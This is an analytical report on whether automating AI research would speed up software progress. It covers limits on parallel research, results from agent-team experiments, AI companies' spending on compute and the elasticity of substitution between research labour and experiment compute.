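Chan and colleagues note that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. They count this in favour of faster progress, because making the model smarter could be worth more than they assume in their calculation.

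### Trammell's limit on parallel research

Economists usually allow for duplicated effort by assuming that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by a fixed factor, which may be less than two. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, challenges this assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), a summary of his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. He argues that the factor can't stay fixed as the number of researchers keeps growing. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test each improvement, usually over several rounds.

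The usual assumption can fail badly, as figures from Chan and colleagues show. They average estimates from three areas of AI research and find that the speed of software progress rises with research labour to the power of 1.4. They use this relationship to study how progress would accelerate after automation, but leave out the sudden jump in the size of the workforce. If the workforce jumped from thousands of researchers to millions, the same relationship would make progress $1000^{1.4}$, or about 16,000, times as fast. The efficiency of training, which they say now doubles every 4.5 months, would double every 12 minutes. They acknowledge that such models may not hold for extremely large workforces.

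Trammell therefore adds another quantity, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers everything that lets researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and combine the results, such as software that coordinates teams of agents. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the amount of research effort or the ability to use it all at once. He thinks effort has usually been scarcer, but automation could quickly reverse that.

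His main result is that past data on software progress cannot show by themselves whether automated research would keep accelerating. Suppose the data put the returns to research effort, r, above 1, which in the usual model is enough for progress to keep accelerating. In Trammell's model there are three possibilities:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual result still holds.
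- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technology that the researchers are working on, progress still accelerates without limit, but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably cause a technological explosion. Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything the others know and read all of their code and results. He expects this to produce a large but one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work in parallel. Developers could eventually also make copies that think less alike than human colleagues do, though today's copies think much more alike.

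This objection is stronger against a software intelligence explosion than against the modest claim, which might need only the one-off gain in coordination to be true.

### How teams of agents perform so far

Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how well research can be divided up. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which adding agents stops helping. A few recent small-scale experiments resemble this.

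In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), up to about 100 copies of a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, worked on the same tasks. When the copies worked independently and only the best result counted, 20 copies achieved 60–94% of the improvement that about 100 did. Teams kept improving for longer as copies were added. From 10 to 20 copies, each extra copy raised the score by 1.27% in teams and by 0.64% when working independently. 100 copies did best when split into several medium-sized teams, rather than working independently or as one team.

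At equal cost, teams of ten agents running on the small model also overtook agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. So using more agents can sometimes make up for a weaker model. But the comparison favours the small model, because its cost covers only chip time, whereas the price of GPT-5.6 Sol's tokens presumably includes OpenAI's profit.

Results on AI research itself are mixed. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared four agents with a single agent on four tasks. The four did better on three tasks, by 21% in one case, but no better on the fourth, which was to improve the training of a small language model. Progress levelled off even when the agents could communicate, and after that another 30 proposals from each agent improved the result by only 1.4%.

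*AutoScientists* (2026) had more success with a similar language-model task, in which each experiment was a five-minute training run on one H100. The agents formed three teams, which worked on the model's design, its training schedule and the method of adjusting its parameters. They found seven improvements in different areas, and the paper attributes the gain to exploring several directions at once. This suggests that extra agents help most when they divide up the problem, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

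Agents can also handle parallel work badly. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents that could run several training jobs at once spent their time fixing problems with the jobs, and so did worse than agents that ran them one after another. Better models may have fewer such problems.

*AIRA_2* (2026) offers a formula for the performance of a group of $N$ research agents after time $t$:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = \alpha \log(\gamma t + 1)\log(\beta N + 1),$$

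where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to the results. If $\beta$ is about 1, a million agents have a $g$ only twice as large as a thousand do. If the thousand score 50, the million score 67. But the researchers chose a formula with diminishing returns before fitting it, and nobody has tested it on anything like a million agents.

These experiments probably understate what a large workforce could do, because every agent worked on the same narrow problem. An AI company has thousands of separate problems, in data, training methods, chip software and testing, and could give each one its own team. If 100 agents were the useful limit for one problem, 2.5 million agents would need 25,000 independent problems worth solving. The agents would also have to combine their solutions into one model, which none of these experiments tested.

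## How AI companies divide compute among experiments, training and customers

A company that wants to run millions of automated researchers has to find chips for them, and most of its chips are already in use. The work it gives up depends on how it was using the chips it reassigns. Companies publish little about how they divide their chips, so the best figures come from leaked accounts and the prospectuses of companies selling shares.

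### OpenAI in 2024

The most cited estimate is Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending. According to press reports, OpenAI's compute costs for 2024 included $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure covered only part of the cost, because OpenAI was spreading it over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it estimated that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. It then added training and research to get $5 billion for research and development (R&D), because outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between them.

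Epoch AI separately estimated the cost of the final training runs of released models. The largest run was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimated used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip. For example, 70,000 chips running for 130 days at $2 an hour would cost about $440 million. The total for all the released models was about $500 million, or a tenth of spending on R&D compute.

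The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, but also for generating training data and for models that OpenAI never released. Nobody outside the company can say how much went to experiments.

It is fairly certain that final runs took a small share. Even at the top of Epoch AI's ranges, GPT-4.5 cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of spending on R&D compute. The totals are less certain, because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and include a projection for the last months of the year. They also probably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, so customers may have used more compute than the $1.8 billion counted.

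### Other companies

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) applies the same method to two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they sold shares in January 2026. Final runs accounted for about 23% of that spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a video model called Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models from the final runs lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%.

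Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs, since they can copy what works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds. If the pattern is real, experiment compute matters most to the leading companies, which are also the closest to automating their research.

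These figures are shares of spending, and final training runs get more operations per dollar than experiments do. If chips achieve 35% of their top speed in final runs and 15% in experiments, a final run that takes 10% of the spending would perform about 21% of the operations, which is still a minority.

Tom's Hardware calculated the most recent figures from Anthropic's prospectus. In the first half of 2026, paying customers accounted for 27% of the company's compute spending and free users for at most another 7%. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, up from at least 51% a year earlier.

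| Company and period | R&D compute | Compute for customers | R&D share of compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Press reports (Epoch AI) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $9 billion | Not known | Not known | Company projection (Epoch AI) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Press reports (Epoch AI) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | $2.4–3.0 billion | At least 66% | Filing, with estimates by Tom's Hardware |
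| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Filing (Epoch AI) |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Filing (Epoch AI) |

The figures for Anthropic in 2025 are provisional. Epoch AI took them from a December 2025 press report that projected a loss of $5.2 billion, before depreciation and some other costs. Anthropic's prospectus shows an operating loss of more than $8 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). The two losses are measured differently, but the gap is large enough that Anthropic may have spent considerably more on compute that year than the table shows.

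Anthropic's research share rose in a year when its revenue grew 14-fold. The company could afford this because its revenue grew much faster than its compute. The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure costs fell from 201% of revenue to 55%.

### Salaries and research compute

Economists who study automated research are also interested in how much companies spend on researchers compared with research compute. OpenAI reportedly paid about $700 million in salaries in 2024, while its accounts list $1 billion for research compute.

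The ratio matters because it may reveal how much each input contributes to progress. If another million dollars of salaries bought more progress than another million dollars of compute, OpenAI should have hired more people until that was no longer true. In the simplest model, the speed of software progress depends on research labour $L$ and experiment compute $C$ as follows:

$$\text{speed} \propto L^{a} C^{1-a}.$$

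A company that follows this rule gets the most progress for its money by spending a fraction $a$ of its research budget on labour. OpenAI's figures give $a = 700/1{,}700$, or about 0.41. With ten times as much labour and the same compute, software progress would then be $10^{0.41} \approx 2.6$ times as fast. This is slightly less than in Cotra's calculation, where labour and experiments are equally important.

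The result depends heavily on what counts as research compute. If OpenAI spent $2 billion on it in 2024, as Epoch AI assumes, $a$ falls to 0.26, and ten times the labour makes progress only 1.8 times as fast. If research compute includes all $4.5 billion of R&D compute outside the final training runs, the speedup is 1.4. The salary figure is also doubtful, because it includes people who do no research but may leave out the shares that make up much of an AI researcher's pay.

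The model also assumes that extra labour always helps by the same proportion, however few chips there are for each researcher, which sceptics dispute. Economists test this assumption by checking whether companies change the ratio of chips to researchers when chips become cheaper relative to staff.

Once AI agents do research, the ratio of labour to compute spending becomes harder to interpret, because the agents do researchers' work but companies record their cost as compute. Suppose a company spends $700 million on staff, $1 billion on experiments and $1 billion on running automated researchers. Labour makes up 63% of this budget if the agents count as labour, and 26% if they count as compute.

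### What an automated researcher displaces

The chips that run automated researchers have to be taken from experiments, training or customers, and taking them from customers is expensive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on compute to serve customers. It can't meet all of its customers' demand, yet it uses most of its compute for research and training. Its managers apparently think research is worth a lot of lost revenue, which fits their plan to "close the loop".

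Anthropic probably gives up less than $14 an hour, because that figure is an average and the customers it turns away may be worth less than the ones it serves. It also runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it may be able to use chips for research overnight, when customers need fewer of them.

Consider a company with a million chips that gives 300,000 to customers, close to Anthropic's proportion. It uses 100,000 for final training runs, 300,000 for experiments and 300,000 for automated researchers. (The division within research is invented, because no company publishes it.) The company now moves 20% of all its chips from customers to research. It could divide them evenly between experiments and agents, or use them all for agents:

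| Use of chips | Before | Divided evenly | All to agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 300,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Final training runs | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Experiments | 300,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 |
| Automated researchers | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| Speed of software progress, if labour and experiments matter equally | 1 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| Speed of software progress, if only experiments matter | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |

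Customers lose two-thirds of their chips, and software progress speeds up by at most a third. Dividing the chips evenly is safer because it works almost equally well whether or not agents can make up for missing experiments.

Moving chips from customers to research is more tempting when the company's stock of chips is growing slowly. If the stock grows 4x a year, research would have received a third more chips within two and a half months anyway. If it grows only 1.5x a year, the same increase takes eight and a half months. But the company can't make this move twice, since it has only 100,000 customer chips left.

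It would also lose much of the income that pays for new chips, though revenue might fall by less than two-thirds because the company could raise prices and keep the customers who pay most. Even a small transfer of compute can be costly. If Anthropic had moved a fifth of the compute serving its customers to research, it would have had about 8% more compute for R&D. At its average revenue per unit of compute, it would have lost about $2.3 billion of sales in the second quarter of 2026. Its operating profit that quarter was close to $1 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026).

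### How a slowdown could change the split

Whether customers or research would get priority depends on the cause of the slowdown. If lenders stop funding data centres, a company needs revenue to buy its next chips, so it would use more of its compute for customers and run fewer experiments. If factories can't make enough chips at any price, extra revenue buys little new compute. The company then has more reason to use the chips it already owns for research, provided it still earns enough to pay its bills.

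Smaller final training runs would do little to solve a shortage of chips for experiments. If a company divided its compute as OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, halving the compute for final runs would give the rest of R&D less than 6% more.

It is easier to go the other way for a while and protect the final runs. Suppose final runs take 10 units of a company's 100 units of R&D compute, and growth in the total slows to 1.5x a year. The company still wants its final runs to grow 4x a year:

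| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All R&D compute | 100 | 150 | 225 |
| Final runs | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| Experiments and everything else | 90 | 110 | 65 |

In the first year, the company can quadruple the compute for its final training runs and still have 22% more for everything else. In the second year, quadrupling it again cuts the compute for everything else by about 41%. Models could therefore keep growing for a year after the slowdown began, with little sign of trouble visible to outsiders, before researchers felt a severe shortage.

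Automated research would increase the share of R&D compute used for inference. So would more reinforcement learning, because the model has to attempt each task many times. A company could therefore use most of its chips for inference even if it served few customers.

### What outsiders cannot see

Anthropic's prospectus combines spending on experiments, final training runs and the internal use of Claude, and the company doesn't disclose how it decides to divide compute between research and customers. The combined spending rose about fivefold in a year, from $1.2 billion to $5.9 billion, but outsiders can't tell which use caused the increase. If most of the extra money went to experiments, Anthropic's faster progress may have depended on running many more of them, and slower growth in computing power would threaten that progress. If most of it went to running Claude agents internally, research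 labour may have contributed more than sceptics expect.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures to make automation easier to track. One is the distribution of compute among R&D activities. Chan and colleagues expect automation to shift compute towards internal inference, which would distinguish the two explanations of Anthropic's spending. Companies would first need a way to classify their computing jobs. This could be difficult because an agent that trains a small model to test an idea uses inference and experiment compute in the same task.

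Another of their measures is compute's share of all R&D spending, which should rise as chips replace people. Companies could calculate it from their existing accounts. A rough version, using all staff costs, gives 88% for OpenAI in 2024, 75% for MiniMax and 72% for Z.ai. These shares were already high when AI systems did little research by themselves, so the change from year to year is more informative than the level. But the change could also mislead, because the share would rise if people ran larger experiments and fall if companies had to pay their researchers more. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend combining several measures, and they also want companies to track how many researchers they employ.

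Because companies may not want rivals to know how they use their chips, the same paper suggests that they report both measures to governments in confidence, with perhaps only industry totals made public. In their paper on a possible intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to report.

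They ask for a more specific breakdown of R&D spending into people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Economists need all three amounts to estimate the returns to research effort. Figures in chip-hours would also help, because the price of a chip can change while its use stays the same. Companies may already have much of this information. Anthropic gave METR its internal figures for spending on AI agents, though the public hasn't seen them.

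## Whether research labour can stand in for experiment compute

A company that automates its research gains an enormous amount of labour, but not necessarily any more chips for experiments. How much faster its software would then improve depends on how well researchers can make up for experiments they can't run. If they can do so without limit, a compute slowdown matters much less. Otherwise, the compute available for experiments limits how fast the software can improve, however many researchers the company has.

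### A model with a ceiling

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with this formula:

$$Y = \left[aK^{p} + (1-a)L^{p}\right]^{1/p}$$

Here $Y$ is the speed of software progress, $K$ is experiment compute and $L$ is research labour. Each is measured relative to its present level, so all three start at 1. The weight $a$, between 0 and 1, is how much compute matters at the starting point. In the simpler formula used earlier for salaries and research compute, $a$ was labour's share. The number $p$ sets how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is $1/(1-p)$.

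If the elasticity is above 1, $p$ is positive, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If the elasticity is exactly 1, $p$ is zero and the formula becomes $Y = K^{a}L^{1-a}$. Each doubling of labour then speeds up progress by the same proportion, without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, $p$ is negative, so $L^{p}$ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. This leaves only the compute term, so the speed can't rise above $a^{1/p}K$.

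Suppose compute stays fixed, the two inputs start out equally important ($a = 0.5$), and labour rises 100-fold. At an elasticity of 1, progress becomes $\sqrt{100} = 10$ times as fast. At $p = -0.4$, an elasticity of about 0.7, $100^{-0.4}$ is about 0.158, so

$$Y = (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.158)^{-2.5} \approx 3.9.$$

Even unlimited labour could raise the speed only to $0.5^{-2.5}$, or about 5.7. Other values of $p$ give very different results:

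| $p$ | Elasticity | Speed with 100x labour | Speed with 1,000,000x labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 30x | 250,000x | None |
| 0 | 1 | 10x | 1,000x | None |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7x | 109x | 1,024x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0x | 24x | 32x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9x | 5.6x | 5.7x |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |

Erdil and Barnett took the 0.7 figure from a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval of labour and capital in American factories. In a passage that Forethought quotes, Erdil and Barnett say an elasticity this low would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved even tenfold. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, isn't sure how they got the tenfold figure.

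A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose the returns to research effort, r, are 1, so that with steady effort the growth rate of software efficiency halves each time efficiency doubles. A company given unlimited labour would at first improve its software 5.7 times as fast as before. By the time the software was 5.7 times as efficient, progress would have slowed to its old rate. If efficiency had been tripling each year before the change, this would take about nine months. The calculation assumes that better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need.

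Most of the debate is about $p$, but the weight $a$ also matters a great deal. OpenAI's reported spending in 2024 suggested that labour was 41% of its research budget, or 26% if research compute is defined more broadly. Using those shares for $a$ lowers the ceiling at $p = -0.4$ from 5.7 to 3.7 or 2.1, respectively.

### What the companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to measure the elasticity at AI companies, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. Their method relies on what companies do when prices change. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. In general, for a company that keeps its costs as low as possible,

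$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{q} + \text{constant},$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity, $w$ is the wage and $q$ is the price of compute.

They collected data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. This gave 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They estimated the elasticity in two versions of the model.

In the raw-compute version, $K$ is the total compute available for research. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily. If the two have equal weights and compute is fixed, 100 times as much labour would make progress about 35 times as fast, and adding more labour could keep speeding it up without limit.

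In the frontier-experiments version, $K$ is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its frontier runs. That number depends on research compute divided by training compute, so it falls if training runs grow faster than the research budget. The estimated elasticity of substitution between research labour and these experiments is −0.10. Negative values aren't possible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

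The two versions disagree because they imply opposite price trends. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages while companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, which suggests that they were replacing labour with compute. But frontier runs grew so fast that a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. If companies spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments even as each one became more expensive, they probably couldn't replace those experiments with labour.

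Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. They point out that if the raw-compute version were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, yet the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. However, the raw-compute version has better data.

The frontier-experiments version has a severe data problem. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. An error of a constant factor would do no harm, but the estimate would suffer if the true ratio changed over time. The number of near-frontier experiments is the ratio multiplied by a constant, so they in effect assumed that this number never changed. They admit in a footnote that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

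If research compute is always a third of training compute, only the number of employees can still vary once the regression controls for training compute. The estimate therefore shows how hiring changed with prices, but contains no independent information about experiments.

The other data are also rough. The headcounts include operations and product staff. The wage data come from financial statements for most of DeepMind's years and three of OpenAI's, and from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites for the rest. Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company was using.

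They repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Data or method | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They call the results qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, so the raw-compute version then has a ceiling too. That ceiling would be very high, at about 325 times the present speed if labour and compute are weighted equally. It is more worrying that recalculating one variable cut the estimate by almost two-thirds.

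Whitfill and Wu list further weaknesses. Their data cover only four companies and a few years, and much of the variation comes from companies scaling up their training runs. A third factor could also have raised both wages and compute use, for example if researchers became better at using large numbers of chips. They also treat all researchers as equally good and assume that AI did none of the research before 2025.

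Later work hasn't produced a better estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and co-authors including Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill say in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions behind the whole debate are shakier than most people realise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that experiment compute could hold back progress but leaves it out of its model.

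### Davidson's reply to the ceiling

Davidson wrote his reply before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates, when the sceptics' best numbers came from other industries. He had heard that the estimates of $p$ from other industries ranged from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings from about 2 to 100. He gives several reasons why these estimates may not apply to AI research.

One problem with these estimates is that most come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automation could multiply research labour by a million. Nobody has tested the formula over anything like that range.

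Most estimates also measure what happens within a year or so. A factory that suddenly doubles its staff can't make full use of them at first, but over time its managers can rearrange the work. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is why an elasticity of 1 describes long-run growth well even though short-run estimates are lower. Davidson thinks automated researchers could reorganise their work within days or weeks. That seems plausible for writing code and sharing results, but reorganising can't help if the company has already found the best use for every chip.

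Another objection is that factory studies measure the effect of adding workers, while automated researchers could also be smarter and faster. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers to compare two imaginary companies, one staffed entirely by researchers of median ability and the other by researchers as good as the company's best. Their median estimate was that the second would make progress 6 times as fast. The gain over a real company would probably be smaller, because its best researchers are already well above the median. But if better researchers could make progress several times as fast with the same headcount and chips, a ceiling of 5.7 for unlimited labour looks too low. The evidence for this is limited, since the eight researchers were guessing about a situation none of them has seen.

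Davidson says that besides running smaller and better-designed experiments, researchers could work on improvements that need few experiments, such as better software around an existing model. The ceiling would then apply only to some kinds of research, and a company could move its researchers to the others. But improvements of those other kinds may run out sooner, especially with millions of researchers working on them.

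His most direct argument is that the ceilings are too low to be credible. He finds it implausible that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress by a factor of less than 10, and somewhat implausible that the factor would be less than 30. He concludes that $p$ is probably between −0.2 and 0. He bases this on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers, and accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling. The estimate also assumes that labour and compute have equal weights. If labour has a weight of only 26%, even $p = -0.2$ gives a ceiling of 4.5.

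Eth and Davidson had assumed that $p$ is zero, which Davidson now thinks is slightly too high. He says that the choice of $p$ within his range makes little difference until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. But the difference is already large with 1,000 times as much labour, when progress is 32 times as fast at $p = 0$ and 10 times as fast at $p = -0.2$. With 100,000 times as much, progress is 316 and 20 times as fast, respectively.

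A reader's comment on Davidson's post makes a historical argument against low ceilings. Since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that set off the deep learning boom, experiment compute has grown by about 8 orders of magnitude, but research labour by only 3 or 4. If neither could easily replace the other, compute should have become so plentiful that more of it was nearly useless. If the two were equally important in 2012, $p$ was −0.4, and labour grew by 3.5 orders of magnitude, doubling experiment compute today would speed up progress by only about 1%, and a sensible company would spend 98% of its research budget on people. But OpenAI appears to have spent more than half of its research budget on compute.

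Davidson finds this a convincing argument against a low $p$ if $K$ means raw compute. He thinks it is weaker if $K$ means near-frontier experiments, because their number hasn't grown by 8 orders of magnitude and may have fallen. Companies would then need to keep buying more compute to run the same number of experiments. A sceptic can therefore keep the low ceiling, but only by accepting that experiments must get larger as frontier runs do.

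### Companies with slower or faster researchers

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, try to estimate the effect of more labour without using a formula. The idea is mainly Greenblatt's. He asks how much a company would suffer if its researchers were fewer and slower, and infers how much it would gain if they were more numerous and faster. Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies:

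| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a frontier AI company | Similar to today's mix, after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| Chips (H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

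AutomatedCorp's fifty years represent a year of work by researchers who think 50 times as fast, and SlowCorp's week represents a year of work by researchers who think at one-fiftieth of normal speed. All three companies have the same total compute, so only the labour differs.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. He argues that if losing that much labour makes a company at least 10 times slower, gaining a similar amount should make it at least 10 times faster. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would be 20 times faster.

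The formula shows where this inference could fail. Greenblatt allows for duplicated effort by increasing staff by a much larger factor than he decreases it. After his adjustments, and ignoring differences in ability, effective labour falls about 150-fold at SlowCorp and rises about 150-fold at AutomatedCorp. At an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, SlowCorp is 12 times slower than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp is 12 times faster, as he expects. At $p = -0.4$, SlowCorp is 36 times slower, but AutomatedCorp is only 4 times faster. Someone who believes in a low ceiling can therefore agree that SlowCorp would be much slower and still expect only a modest gain from automation.

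Greenblatt considers the possibility that losing research labour would slow progress a lot but extra labour would add little. A farm with a hundredth of its water, for example, would grow far less wheat, but a hundred times as much water would hardly help. He doubts that AI research is like this, because compute has already grown more than 10-million-fold since AlexNet without making either labour or compute useless. He also imagines aliens, whose researchers are slower and less able than ours, asking whether companies with researchers like ours would make faster progress. He argues that we should expect similar gains from researchers better than ours, unless we have some reason to think that human researchers are just at the point where extra labour stops helping.

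Some evidence suggests that we are not in the aliens' position. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per researcher, and its staff could hardly write enough code to use them all, whereas researchers at real companies ask for more chips. This shows that compute is scarce today, but not how much more a better workforce could get from it.

Commenters on *Slow corporations* also point out that companies have adapted their methods to the labour and compute they have. SlowCorp couldn't complete an ordinary frontier run in a week. If AI research had always had few researchers and vast numbers of chips, companies would have built systems to search for improvements automatically. The fair comparison is with a SlowCorp from that world, and one commenter found it impossible to guess how well that company would do.

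The thought experiment gives good reason to think that the quantity and speed of labour matter, but it doesn't show how much more labour would help a company that is already short of chips. Greenblatt also expects software progress to slow if growth in compute slows around 2030, because extra compute drives part of that progress. Even a 20-fold speedup would then apply to a slower rate of progress.

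### What five researchers expected in 2024

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Each imagined a scenario in which 30 AI copies replaced each employee and thought 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. The copies ran on additional chips, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate.

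| Researcher | Speedup of a past project | Overall progress | Gain in experiment speed from running smaller ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 3 years' worth in 2; 10 in 4–5; 30 in 10 | 5% |
| 2 | 2–10x | 5 years' worth in 1.5 | More than from fixing all bugs (1.5–2x) |
| 3 | 8–11x, possibly far more | 60 years' worth in 3 | 10x |
| 4 | 10x | 3 years' worth in 0.3; 10 in 3–4 | "Massively" faster |
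| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' worth in 1; 10 in 1–2 | 15–20% |

Most of them named the time needed to run experiments as the main limit. One said his company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. But they disagreed widely about how far labour could get around this limit. Estimates of the gain from allocating people and chips better ranged from 5% to 100x.

The researchers also disagreed about whether the speedup would shrink or grow over time. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to come 10 times as fast, but ten years' worth to come only about three times as fast, perhaps because the easy gains would run out. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speedup to be larger over longer periods. One of the five thought progress might speed up because a new approach as important as the transformer would probably appear within 3 to 10 years, and abundant labour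 would find it sooner.

Forethought summarises the interview answers as overall progress 2 to 20 times as fast, which includes the contribution from growing compute. In the earlier example, where compute grows 4x a year and software efficiency 3x, software would have to improve about 3.3 to 44 times as fast to produce that speedup. With 900 times as much labour and equal weights, the formula gives a software speedup of 4.8x at $p = -0.4$, 10x at $p = -0.2$ and 30x at $p = 0$. All three fall within the 3.3x to 44x range, so the interviews are compatible with every position in the debate.

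The interviewers recruited a small sample through their own contacts, and they think it best represents researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The researchers also answered when AI systems could do little research, so nobody could check their answers against experience. METR's more recent finding that experiments were unlikely to hold Anthropic back within a year is better evidence, but it too concerns a company whose compute was growing.

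### What happens while compute stays fixed

Many models of automated research avoid the ceiling by giving labour and compute fixed exponents, which amounts to assuming an elasticity of 1. The exponent on labour then determines how much extra labour speeds up progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7 for cognitive labour, because wages make up about 70% of American spending on research and development. With that exponent, 100 times as much labour makes progress 25 times as fast.

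That figure describes research across the whole economy, where the other inputs are physical labour and equipment. AI companies spend much more of their research budgets on compute. With OpenAI's labour shares of 41% and 26% as exponents, the same increase in labour makes progress 6.6 or 3.3 times as fast. The 3.3x speedup is smaller than the 3.9x that the formula gives with equal weights and $p = -0.4$. So for a hundredfold increase in labour, a model with no ceiling can give a smaller speedup than a model with a low ceiling.

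The models differ more in what happens afterwards. Whitfill and Wu worked out when progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Their conditions are easier to compare in terms of r, the returns to research effort, where effort means labour and experiments combined:

| Elasticity | Speed with 100x labour, equal weights | Progress keeps accelerating if |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 (2.58, for example) | 35x | r is above 1 |
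| Exactly 1 (fixed exponents) | 10x | r is above 2 |
| Below 1 (0.7, for example) | 3.9x, never above 5.7x | Each improvement makes the next proportionally easier to find |

With fixed exponents, r has to be higher because better software increases only labour, which is half of the research effort. If labour's exponent were 0.26, r would have to be almost 4.

If the elasticity is below 1, the condition is so demanding that, if it were met, a fixed human staff with a fixed number of chips would also produce ever faster progress. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. More likely, progress would speed up after automation and then slow as improvements became harder to find.

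A compute slowdown is less severe than this because experiment compute would still grow. The ceiling rises in proportion to $K$, so if experiment compute grew 1.5x a year, the maximum speed would also rise 1.5x a year, before any loss from improvements getting harder to find. A low ceiling can therefore rule out a software intelligence explosion but still let automated research make up for some or all of a slowdown.

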